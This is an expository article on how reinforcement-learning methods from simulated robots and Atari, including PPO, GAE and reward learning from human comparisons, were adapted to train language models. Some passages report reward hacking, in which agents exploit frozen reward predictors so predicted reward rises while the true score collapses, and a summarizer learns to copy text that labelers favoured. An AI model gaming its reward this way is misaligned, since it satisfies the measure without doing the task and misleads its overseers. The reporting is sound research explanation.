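# Techniques carried from continuous-control reinforcement learning into language-model training

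## Reinforcement learning on simulated robots and on text

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A scoring rule gives the outcome of the program's actions a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more probable. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers developed many of today's methods on simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo and on Atari video games. Researchers later applied these methods to language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use on language models to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm OpenAI researchers had published five years earlier for robots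 and games.

### A walker and a problem solver

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in which a simulated humanoid has to learn to run. The state is a set of 33 numbers describing the body at a given moment, and the action is a set of torques, one for each of 10 actuated joints. The policy is a neural network that maps the state to a probability distribution over torques. Every hundredth of a second, the program samples an action from that distribution, and the physics simulator MuJoCo computes where the body goes next.

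Each step also yields a reward:

$$r = v_{\text{fwd}} - 10^{-5}\lVert u\rVert^2 - 10^{-5}\lVert f_{\text{impact}}\rVert^2 + 0.2,$$

where $v_{\text{fwd}}$ is forward velocity, $u$ the vector of torques and $f_{\text{impact}}$ the impact forces. So the humanoid gains by moving forward and loses a little by straining or stamping. The constant 0.2 rewards staying upright. Without it, the penalties might make a quick fall the best available policy, because an episode (one run from start to finish) ends as soon as the centre of mass drops below 0.8 metres. Otherwise it ends after 2,000 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and training tries to raise its expected value.

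A language model given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" writes its solution in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each transition appends the chosen token to the state. An episode is one response, which ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The reward is zero at every token except the last, where a checking program gives 1 if the answer is 408 and 0 otherwise, so the return equals that final reward.

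Many control algorithms also multiply a reward that arrives $l$ steps later by $\gamma^l$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Schulman and colleagues got their best running gaits with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, so later rewards are not discounted.

The literature is divided on whether to treat each token as an action. *CPGD* (2025) describes both a token-level process, as above, and a response-level process, in which the whole response is one action and the episode ends after a single step. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes the response-level view when comparing standard reinforcement learning with the language-model version, and on that view there are no state transitions. PPO's formulas work at the token level. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the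 logarithms of its token probabilities, so both views give exactly the same gradient if every token in a response gets the same weight. They differ once an algorithm gives different tokens different credit, or limits the change in each token's probability separately.

### The policy gradient

Write $\tau$ for an episode, $R(\tau)$ for its return and $\theta$ for the weights of the policy network $\pi_\theta$. The quantity to maximize is the expected return, $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the episode under the policy. For any positive function, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, and therefore

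$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an episode is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the initial state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each transition. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The rest have gradient zero, which leaves

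$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The method runs the policy, then makes each action it took more probable in proportion to the return that followed. The transition terms drop out of the gradient, so the method doesn't require differentiating through the physics of a foot hitting the floor, which made it attractive for robots. The same formula applies to text, where the transitions are trivial anyway.

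The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If a solution goes wrong, a sensible line before the mistake is penalized as much as the mistake itself. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance grows with the length of the episode, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. Many of the techniques that language-model training inherited from control research exist to reduce this noise.

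The simplest remedy is to subtract a number from the return before using it as a weight. Call this baseline $b(s)$. Its contribution to the expected gradient at state $s$ is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0,$$

because probabilities always sum to one. The proof needs $b$ to come out of the sum, so $b$ must not depend on the sampled action. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state the condition for language models: given the prompt, the baseline has to be independent of the response whose reward it corrects. It may depend on other responses to the same prompt. The same argument lets one discard all rewards earned before an action, since the action could not have influenced them, and weight each action only by the return from that point on.

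A toy case shows how much a baseline can help. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and their rewards are 101 and 99. A single parameter controls the choice, the difference between the tokens' logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities). The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better token and −0.5 for the other, so a single sample gives an estimate of either 50.5 or −49.5. The true gradient is the average, 0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 100 from the rewards changes the two estimates to $1\times0.5$ and $-1\times-0.5$, which both equal 0.5, so no noise remains. In real problems some noise always remains, but subtracting the baseline still leaves the average unchanged.

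### Advantage, ratio, divergence, entropy

The natural baseline is the return that the policy would collect on average from the current state. This is the value,

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}[\text{return from } s],$$

and the corresponding quantity for a state with its next action already fixed is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Their difference is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. According to Schulman and colleagues, weighting actions by their advantages gives almost the lowest variance possible.

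If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model, continuing from there, gets the answer right. A line that raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 has an advantage of 0.3. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) estimated these advantages for model-written solutions to competition problems and found that most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success. In the example they show, the model always completes the solution correctly after one particular step.

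The true value function is unknown, so many algorithms train a second network, called the value network or critic, to predict it from the state. Training minimizes the squared error between the network's predictions and the returns the policy collected. For the humanoid, the critic was a small network of the same shape as the policy, but with one output instead of ten. For language models, it is typically another copy of the model, with an output layer that produces a single number instead of token probabilities, so it takes a lot of memory.

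Three further quantities compare or describe probability distributions. The probability ratio,

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

divides the probability of a sampled action under the policy in training by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It equals 1 until the weights change. Multiplying by this ratio makes it possible to take several gradient steps on one batch of data, since it corrects for the fact that the updated policy would have sampled those actions more or less often. The correction is partial. As Han and Hu explain, token-level ratios adjust the choice of token at each prefix but not how often the policy reaches that prefix, so the result is the gradient of a surrogate objective. Improving the surrogate improves the true objective only while the two policies stay close. Hence the idea of a trust region, a limit on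 how far one update may move the policy from the one that produced the data.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of that distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and its value generally depends on the order of the distributions. In control, it usually compares the policy before and after an update, so limiting it restricts the size of each step. Language-model training also compares the current policy with a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. Limiting this second divergence restricts how far the policy can move from that copy over the whole of training.

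Entropy describes the spread of a single distribution:

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

It is zero if one token has all the probability. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens it reaches its maximum of about 10.8 nats when all are equally likely. Trained language models sit far below that ceiling. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, looked at a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 and found that, after the first token of a response, roughly 60% of the probability at each step lay on the single likeliest token and more than 90% on the top 16. (For continuous actions such as torques, an integral replaces the sum in both definitions.)

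### One PPO training step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that alternates between collecting data and updating on it. One pass through the loop, including additions from later practice, goes as follows.

1. Sample. The current policy generates a batch of episodes, and the software records the probability of every action. The 2015 humanoid runs used 50,000 time steps per batch, which is at least 25 episodes. Ahmadian and colleagues used 512 responses per batch on a summarization task.

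2. Score. The simulator supplies rewards as the walker moves. For text, scoring happens after the response is complete, either with a reward model (a network fitted to human comparisons of responses) or with a program that checks the answer.

3. Estimate advantages. The value network predicts a value for every state in the batch, and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines its prediction errors into one advantage per action. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later relative of PPO common in the training of reasoning models, has no value network and compares each response's reward with the mean over several responses to the same prompt.

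4. Normalize. Implementations commonly subtract the mean of the advantages and divide by their standard deviation, so that the size of an update does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The pseudocode of 2017 contains no such line.

5. Update with clipping. The optimizer makes several passes over the batch in small portions. PPO clips the probability ratio, which removes the incentive to push it beyond a set interval around 1, and this serves as a cheap stand-in for a trust region. At the first gradient step every ratio is exactly 1 and the clip does nothing. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. The value network, where there is one, trains on the same data.

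6. Regularize. An entropy bonus favours policies that keep their options open, and a KL penalty holds a language model near the reference model.

The last item, though a distinct idea, is rarely a separate stage of the program. The entropy bonus is a term in the loss of step 5. PPO-based training from human feedback usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token before step 3, so strictly speaking every token has a small positive or negative reward of its own. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. After the update, the new policy replaces the old one and the loop starts again.

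Training a simulated robot with PPO involves two small networks and a simulator. Training a language model with PPO and a reward model can require holding four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. This memory use gave researchers a reason to ask which parts they could remove, apart from any theoretical mismatch between PPO and language models.

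### The two settings side by side

The control column below describes the 2015 humanoid. In the text column, the vocabulary size of 50,257 comes from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the parameter count comes from Pythia-6.9B, one of the models in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments.

| | Simulated humanoid | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | 33 numbers | prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | 10 continuous torques | 1 token out of 50,257 |
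| Form of the policy's output | Gaussian distribution over torques | one probability per token |
| Size of the policy | three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Starting point | random weights | pretrained, usually also fine-tuned |
| Reward | at every step | usually one, at the end |
| Episode | up to 2,000 steps of 0.01 s | one response, from a few dozen tokens to tens of thousands |
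| Discount factor | 0.99–0.995 worked best | usually 1 |
| Next state | result of a physics computation | old text plus the new token |
| Possible restart points | usually only the initial state | any prefix |

Transitions in text generation are deterministic, so all the randomness lies in the policy. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) writes the whole transition function as concatenation. Yang and colleagues call this determinism a key distinction from typical reinforcement learning, but Lambert remarks that many control environments are deterministic too, including the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart. The larger difference is that the transition rule for text is known in advance and trivial to compute. Because transitions are deterministic, the advantage is exactly $A(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ (with $\gamma=1$). In a random environment, this formula would hold only on average over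 possible next states.

It also follows that any intermediate state can be recovered. To return to the fortieth token of a solution, one feeds the prompt and the first forty tokens back into the model and samples again. Kazemnejad and colleagues contrast this with the usual robot and game environments, where such resets are rare; Gym, the standard software interface, offers a reset only to the initial state. Branching from intermediate states predates its use on text. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor from 2015, had a variant called "vine" that did this to estimate values, but its inventors noted that it needed an environment with this kind of reset. Language models meet this requirement by default, so one can estimate the value of a prefix by sampling from it instead of training a network to predict it.

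Pretraining matters at least as much. The humanoid's policy began with random weights and needed 1,000 batches, equivalent to 5.8 days of continuous movement, to learn a stable gait. It could learn because it received a reward at every step, so even a lurch forward earned some credit. A language model with random weights and one reward at the end would get no credit for partial progress. If a correct answer required one specific sequence of ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, random sampling would produce it about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. A pretrained model already solves some of its training problems, and reinforcement learning can make those successes more frequent. It also starts with abilities worth keeping, such as fluent grammar, which careless optimization can damage. The 2015 experiments had no counterpart to a reference model because the humanoid's initial policy had no abilities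 to preserve.

Nearness between actions is the subtlest of the differences. The policies in the PPO paper's MuJoCo experiments output the mean $\mu$ of a Gaussian distribution over each torque, with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. When a torque $a$ turns out well, the update moves the mean towards it, and every torque in that neighbourhood becomes more likely as well. This is sensible, because a slightly stronger push at the knee has nearly the same effect. A language model's output layer has no such geometry. It turns one logit $z_k$ per token into a probability, and the gradient of the log-probability of a sampled token $a$ with respect to $z_k$ is

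$$\mathbb{1}[k=a]-\pi(k\mid s).$$

Raising the sampled token's probability lowers every other token's probability in proportion to its current value, whether that token is a synonym or nonsense. When the update raises 408 in "the answer is 408", the token for 407 gets no more benefit than the token for "banana". However, the layers beneath the output share weights, and related tokens often move together in practice. Atari joystick inputs also have no ordering, but there are at most 18 combinations of them, compared with tens of thousands of tokens.

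### Sources other than MuJoCo

Some techniques in language-model training came from outside work on simulated robots. The policy gradient with a baseline goes back to REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The PPO paper credits its entropy bonus to Williams and to a 2016 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues that is best known for its Atari results. It did not use the bonus when comparing clipping with KL penalties on MuJoCo.

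PPO was originally tested on both continuous control and Atari games, and its results were weaker on Atari. On continuous control, it beat the alternatives on almost every task. Across 49 Atari games, it learned faster than its competitors, with the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, but a rival algorithm called ACER had the best final performance in 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO. Atari actions are discrete, like tokens, so a reader in 2017 might reasonably have expected PPO to do less well on text than the robot results suggested.

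Text generation also had its own reinforcement-learning literature. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues trained recurrent networks on whole-sequence scores in 2016. A year later, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues used an actor-critic method for sequence prediction, training a policy together with a value network. Ahmadian and colleagues cite both among the papers behind a common belief that plain REINFORCE is too noisy for the large vocabularies used in text generation. They attribute the problem to random or weak starting points. They argue that a strong pretrained model already concentrates probability on so few tokens that noise is a minor problem and much of PPO's protection against it is unnecessary. Their experiments support this for models of about 7 billion parameters that wrote short summaries and chat replies. The chat replies averaged roughly 16 to 104 tokens, depending on the method,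 so they are an easier test of the claim than long chains of reasoning.

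## Learning a reward from human comparisons

The humanoid's reward was a hand-written formula, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Anyone can recognize a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula over joint angles and velocities that rewards a backflip without also rewarding something easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the formula with a neural network fitted to human judgments of short videos. They tested the idea on MuJoCo robots and Atari games, and five years later OpenAI used a later version of the method to train InstructGPT.

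Deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person reward the agent directly would have taken far too much of that person's time. Instead, people judged a small sample of the behaviour, and a reward network trained on their judgements scored the rest. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

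### Three processes at once

The method trains two networks, a policy and a reward predictor $\hat r(o,a)$, which turns an observation and an action into a number. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one.
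3. Supervised learning fits the predictor to the comparisons collected so far.

The three processes run asynchronously. The policy's behaviour goes to people for comparison, their comparisons train the reward predictor, and the predictor's new weights go back to the process that trains the policy. The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy trains on it. Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods because these had worked with changing rewards before. They used TRPO for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler method with a value network, for Atari. They did not use PPO, which came out the same year. They kept the algorithms' usual settings except for TRPO's entropy bonus, which they adjusted to keep the policy exploring.

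Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds. Robot clips were 1.5 seconds long, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task, and Atari clips were 25 time steps long. The person could choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the software discarded the pair. The average answer took 3 to 5 seconds. Most of the labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and worked from a sentence or two of instructions. For the two-legged walker, the better clip was the one in which the body moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker.

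The standard versions of these tasks contain hints about the goal, which the researchers removed. For example, if an episode ends whenever the robot falls, the agent can infer that falling matters. The researchers replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn, like the rest of the reward. They also dropped the penalty on large torques, which a person watching a video can't see, and blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

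### The loss, with an example

To fit the predictor, one needs a rule that connects predicted rewards to human choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(o_t,a_t)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip $\sigma$. The model gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

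$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}.$$

In the same way, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

Suppose the predictor gives the three steps of clip A the rewards 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the three steps of clip B the rewards 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. The sums are 1.2 and 0.2, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$. The loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$ if the person chooses A and $-\ln 0.27\approx 1.31$ if the person chooses B. In the second case, training will push the two sums closer together or reverse their order.

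The loss has the same derivative with respect to each of A's three step rewards (−0.27 when the person chooses A), so one comparison can't show which of the three steps made the clip good. The predictor can learn this only because similar observations appear in other clips, alongside different ones. Once it has, it supplies a reward at every time step, as the hand-written formula did, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm doesn't have to change. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the loss for clips of equal length, which is one reason the researchers normalized the predictions before using them.

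Christiano and colleagues added several things to this basic scheme, including an allowance for human error. Under the plain formula, an error has almost no probability when the rewards differ greatly, so a single mistake produces a large loss. If the clips' summed rewards differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Each choice then has a probability of at least 5%, and the same mistake produces a loss of about 3.

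The method also used an ensemble, usually of three reward predictors, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons. The reward was the average of their normalized outputs. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The MuJoCo experiments covered eight tasks whose existing reward functions were hidden from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. The results from human comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from a single run and one of the researchers did the labeling for two of the tasks (Reacher and Cheetah).

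To get more data, the researchers also used a synthetic labeler that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 of these labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, probably because the predictor assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which gave the agents useful feedback earlier. On the four-legged Ant, human labels clearly produced better results than synthetic ones, apparently because the researchers had instructed people to prefer an upright robot.

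Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, were mixed. On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse. Synthetic labels matched or came close to the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, but never did on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human labels, the agent failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, whose short clips are confusing to watch. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels beat a standard agent that saw the true score. A random explorer rarely overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

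The researchers then tested the method on the kind of task that had motivated it, where no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and the evidence consists of videos because there was no true reward to measure against.

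Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about \$25 for computing. With labels already this cheap, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

### What happened without each part

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. In the most instructive case, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned not to lose points but not to score any, and it would play extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The predictor had been trained only on clips from an early policy, and it captured only part of the true reward. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips didn't cover. Christiano and colleagues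 concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

Comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while to understand what they were looking at, and beyond that point their time grew in line with the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose roughly the shortest clip length at which time grew this way. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, which had asked people to compare entire trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

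Fitting the predictor to comparisons also worked much better on the robot tasks than fitting it to the clips' true total rewards, probably because those totals varied so much in size. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. Choosing questions by disagreement was the most dispensable part, since on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

### Starting from demonstrations

All of these agents began with random weights, and a person can't give much useful feedback on a policy that never does anything interesting. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained the policy to imitate an expert's recorded games, then improved it with a reward learned from comparisons. They also estimated that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time, so demonstrations are a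 quicker way to teach the basics.

The experiments covered nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 labels per game, mostly synthetic. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, comparisons alone led to no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The policy was a variant of deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient, so reward learning evidently didn't depend on the choice of algorithm.

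Ibarz and colleagues also took reward predictors from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. This never worked significantly better than learning the reward and the policy together, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it worked much worse. The agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the actual game score collapsed. Persistent failures of this kind, known as reward hacking, appeared only with frozen predictors. When labels were still being collected, the annotator could mark an exploit as bad as soon as it appeared in the clips.

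Language-model training later adopted this paper's order, imitation first and then a learned reward. It also usually froze the reward model, so the loopholes remain a problem. The KL penalty is partly a response to this problem.

### From video clips to GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both papers. The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, now trained with PPO. Because scoring text requires understanding it, the reward model was a second copy of the language model, with a new output layer that produced one number. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the original model.

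Labelers saw a prompt $x$ with four possible responses and chose the best. Reading the prompt takes most of the effort in such a task, so it pays to ask for a choice among four. If the labeler chose response $b$, the loss was

$$-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry loss extended from two options to four.

In two of the tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a novel for about 24 tokens in a style that was either cheerful or vividly descriptive. After training with 5,000 labels, labelers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 labels gave no clear improvement. The model also beat one trained on a sentiment classifier in 77% of comparisons, so the human labels captured something the classifier missed.

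The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, with up to 60,000 labels each. Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting labels. In offline collection, labelers judged only the original model's output. In online collection, they judged the current policy's output as training continued, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. The choice made no difference for the style tasks. For news summaries, labelers preferred the online model about 65% of the time. For Reddit summaries, the paper reports 64% in its detailed results and 71% in its introduction. These results agree with the Pong result but are weaker evidence, because training runs varied considerably and the researchers could not afford to repeat them with human labelers.

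The summarizer mostly copied from the source text. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries verbatim. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers" because they varied which sentences they copied and skipped greetings and other preamble. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But a program that copied the first three sentences of the text beat the model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

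Copying helped keep summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per dataset and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation on reference summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, but this doesn't explain why they preferred copied sentences to decent summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model learned to favor copying, and PPO optimized for it.

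Quality control was difficult because even careful raters disagreed. On four-way choices, where random guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. They also warned against judging a model with the same pool of labelers who trained it, because a high score would show that the model satisfies those labelers, but not necessarily that its summaries are good.

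Online collection, which was supposed to guard against exploits, made this one harder to catch because bad labels had often entered training before anyone could review them. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches as a compromise: collecting labels, fitting the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, then repeating with samples from the new policy.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the version that followed this advice. It started from a policy already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries and returned to comparing summaries in pairs, drawn from the current policy, the initial policy, people and several baselines. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred the resulting model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. That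 is well below the 96% reported in 2019 but more believable, given that the 2019 labelers also preferred three copied sentences to the reference 97% of the time.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost any request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected human comparisons of model outputs for prompts that customers had submitted to its API, and used them to fine-tune GPT-3. According to Lambert, the three stages of training used roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for PPO. Later in 2022, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected data.

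### One score for the whole response

Between 2017 and 2019, the learned reward changed from a score for each step to a score for a whole response. The robots' predictor took one observation and one action, and its sum over a clip was used to predict people's choices. GPT-2's reward model took a prompt and a complete response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as giving zero reward to every token before the last and the entire response's score to the last token. Most reward models accordingly compute their score from the network's internal state at the final token.

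Language-model researchers went back to comparing whole episodes, as Akrour and colleagues had done, because people can tell good running from bad in a second and a half, but a fragment from the middle of a summary is hard to rate on its own. The drawback is that the learned reward no longer helps to work out which actions mattered. While the Hopper policy trained, the predictor helped with this by spreading the credit for a clip over its time steps. For text, the advantage estimator has to assign all the credit within a response from a single number.

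Comparisons of text also determine less about the reward than comparisons of robot clips did. The robot clips generally began in different states, so the choices placed all of a robot's behaviour on a common scale. Labelers of text compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to only one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The score can therefore rank the answers to one question, but on its own it is poor evidence that an answer to one question is better than an answer to another.

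Some researchers have tried to restore intermediate rewards with a process reward model, which scores each step in a chain of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. This gives feedback after every step instead of only at the end of the response, but the training data is more expensive because someone has to label the steps.

### Checked answers, and where learned rewards remain

In mathematics and programming, a reward model is often unnecessary, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in late 2024, in their work on the model Tülu 3. They used it as a short last stage of training, on about 10,000 prompts, after a stage that used about a million preference pairs. It was the main stage of training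 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025.

Replacing the reward model with a checker was simple because the reward was already a single number at the end of the response. Pan and colleagues observe that the two kinds of training differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the structure of the algorithm. A checker also avoids the weakness seen in Christiano's Pong players and Ibarz's frozen predictors. As training changes the policy, a reward model has to score outputs unlike the examples it learned from, and even minor rewording can change its score substantially. A program that checks whether the answer is 408 works equally well on any text. But this method only works where such a check exists, and it gives the same reward to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning as to a sound proof.

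Learned rewards are still used for tasks without a checkable answer, such as improving tone, helpfulness and the quality of prose. DeepSeek-R1's training ends with a stage that uses checked answers for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that training on human preferences is one component of a longer process, and that most of the innovation has moved to verifiable rewards and reasoning. It is hard to know how much the leading commercial models still rely on learned rewards, because their developers don't publish full training recipes.

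Even training on preferences does not require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and it dominated openly published recipes through 2024. Language models are also increasingly used instead of people to choose between two responses. This makes labels considerably cheaper, but Pan and colleagues report that these models tend to favour their own output and that their choices can depend on the order in which the two answers are presented.

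## Generalized advantage estimation over long token sequences

A reward model or a checking program gives a whole response one number, but PPO needs an advantage for every token, which is usually computed with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The formula had already appeared in papers from 1998 and 2009, and Schulman and colleagues popularized it with their analysis in their 2015 work on the humanoid. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the estimate relies on the value network's predictions and how much on the rewards the policy collected. Values of λ slightly below 1 worked best on robots. Language-model researchers kept that setting, which suited short summaries much better than long chains of reasoning.

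### From one step to many

Let $V$ be the value network's prediction, which may be wrong. The simplest estimate of an action's advantage looks one step ahead:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

This is the temporal-difference error. It compares the prediction before the action with the reward plus the prediction after it. One can also collect $k$ rewards before turning to the network:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k-1}+\gamma^kV(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)=\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\delta_{t+l}.$$

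The second equality holds because each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once. Using a prediction in place of rewards not yet collected is called bootstrapping. When $k$ is small, the estimate bootstraps early and errors in the network affect it a lot, while a large $k$ adds noise from all the actions in between.

GAE takes a weighted average over every $k$, with weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ on the $k$-step estimate. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ occurs in all the estimates with $k>l$, whose weights add up to $\lambda^l$, so

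$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge1}\lambda^{k-1}\hat A_t^{(k)}=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At λ = 0, the sum is just $\delta_t$. At λ = 1, it equals the discounted return minus $V(s_t)$, and the value network serves only as a baseline.

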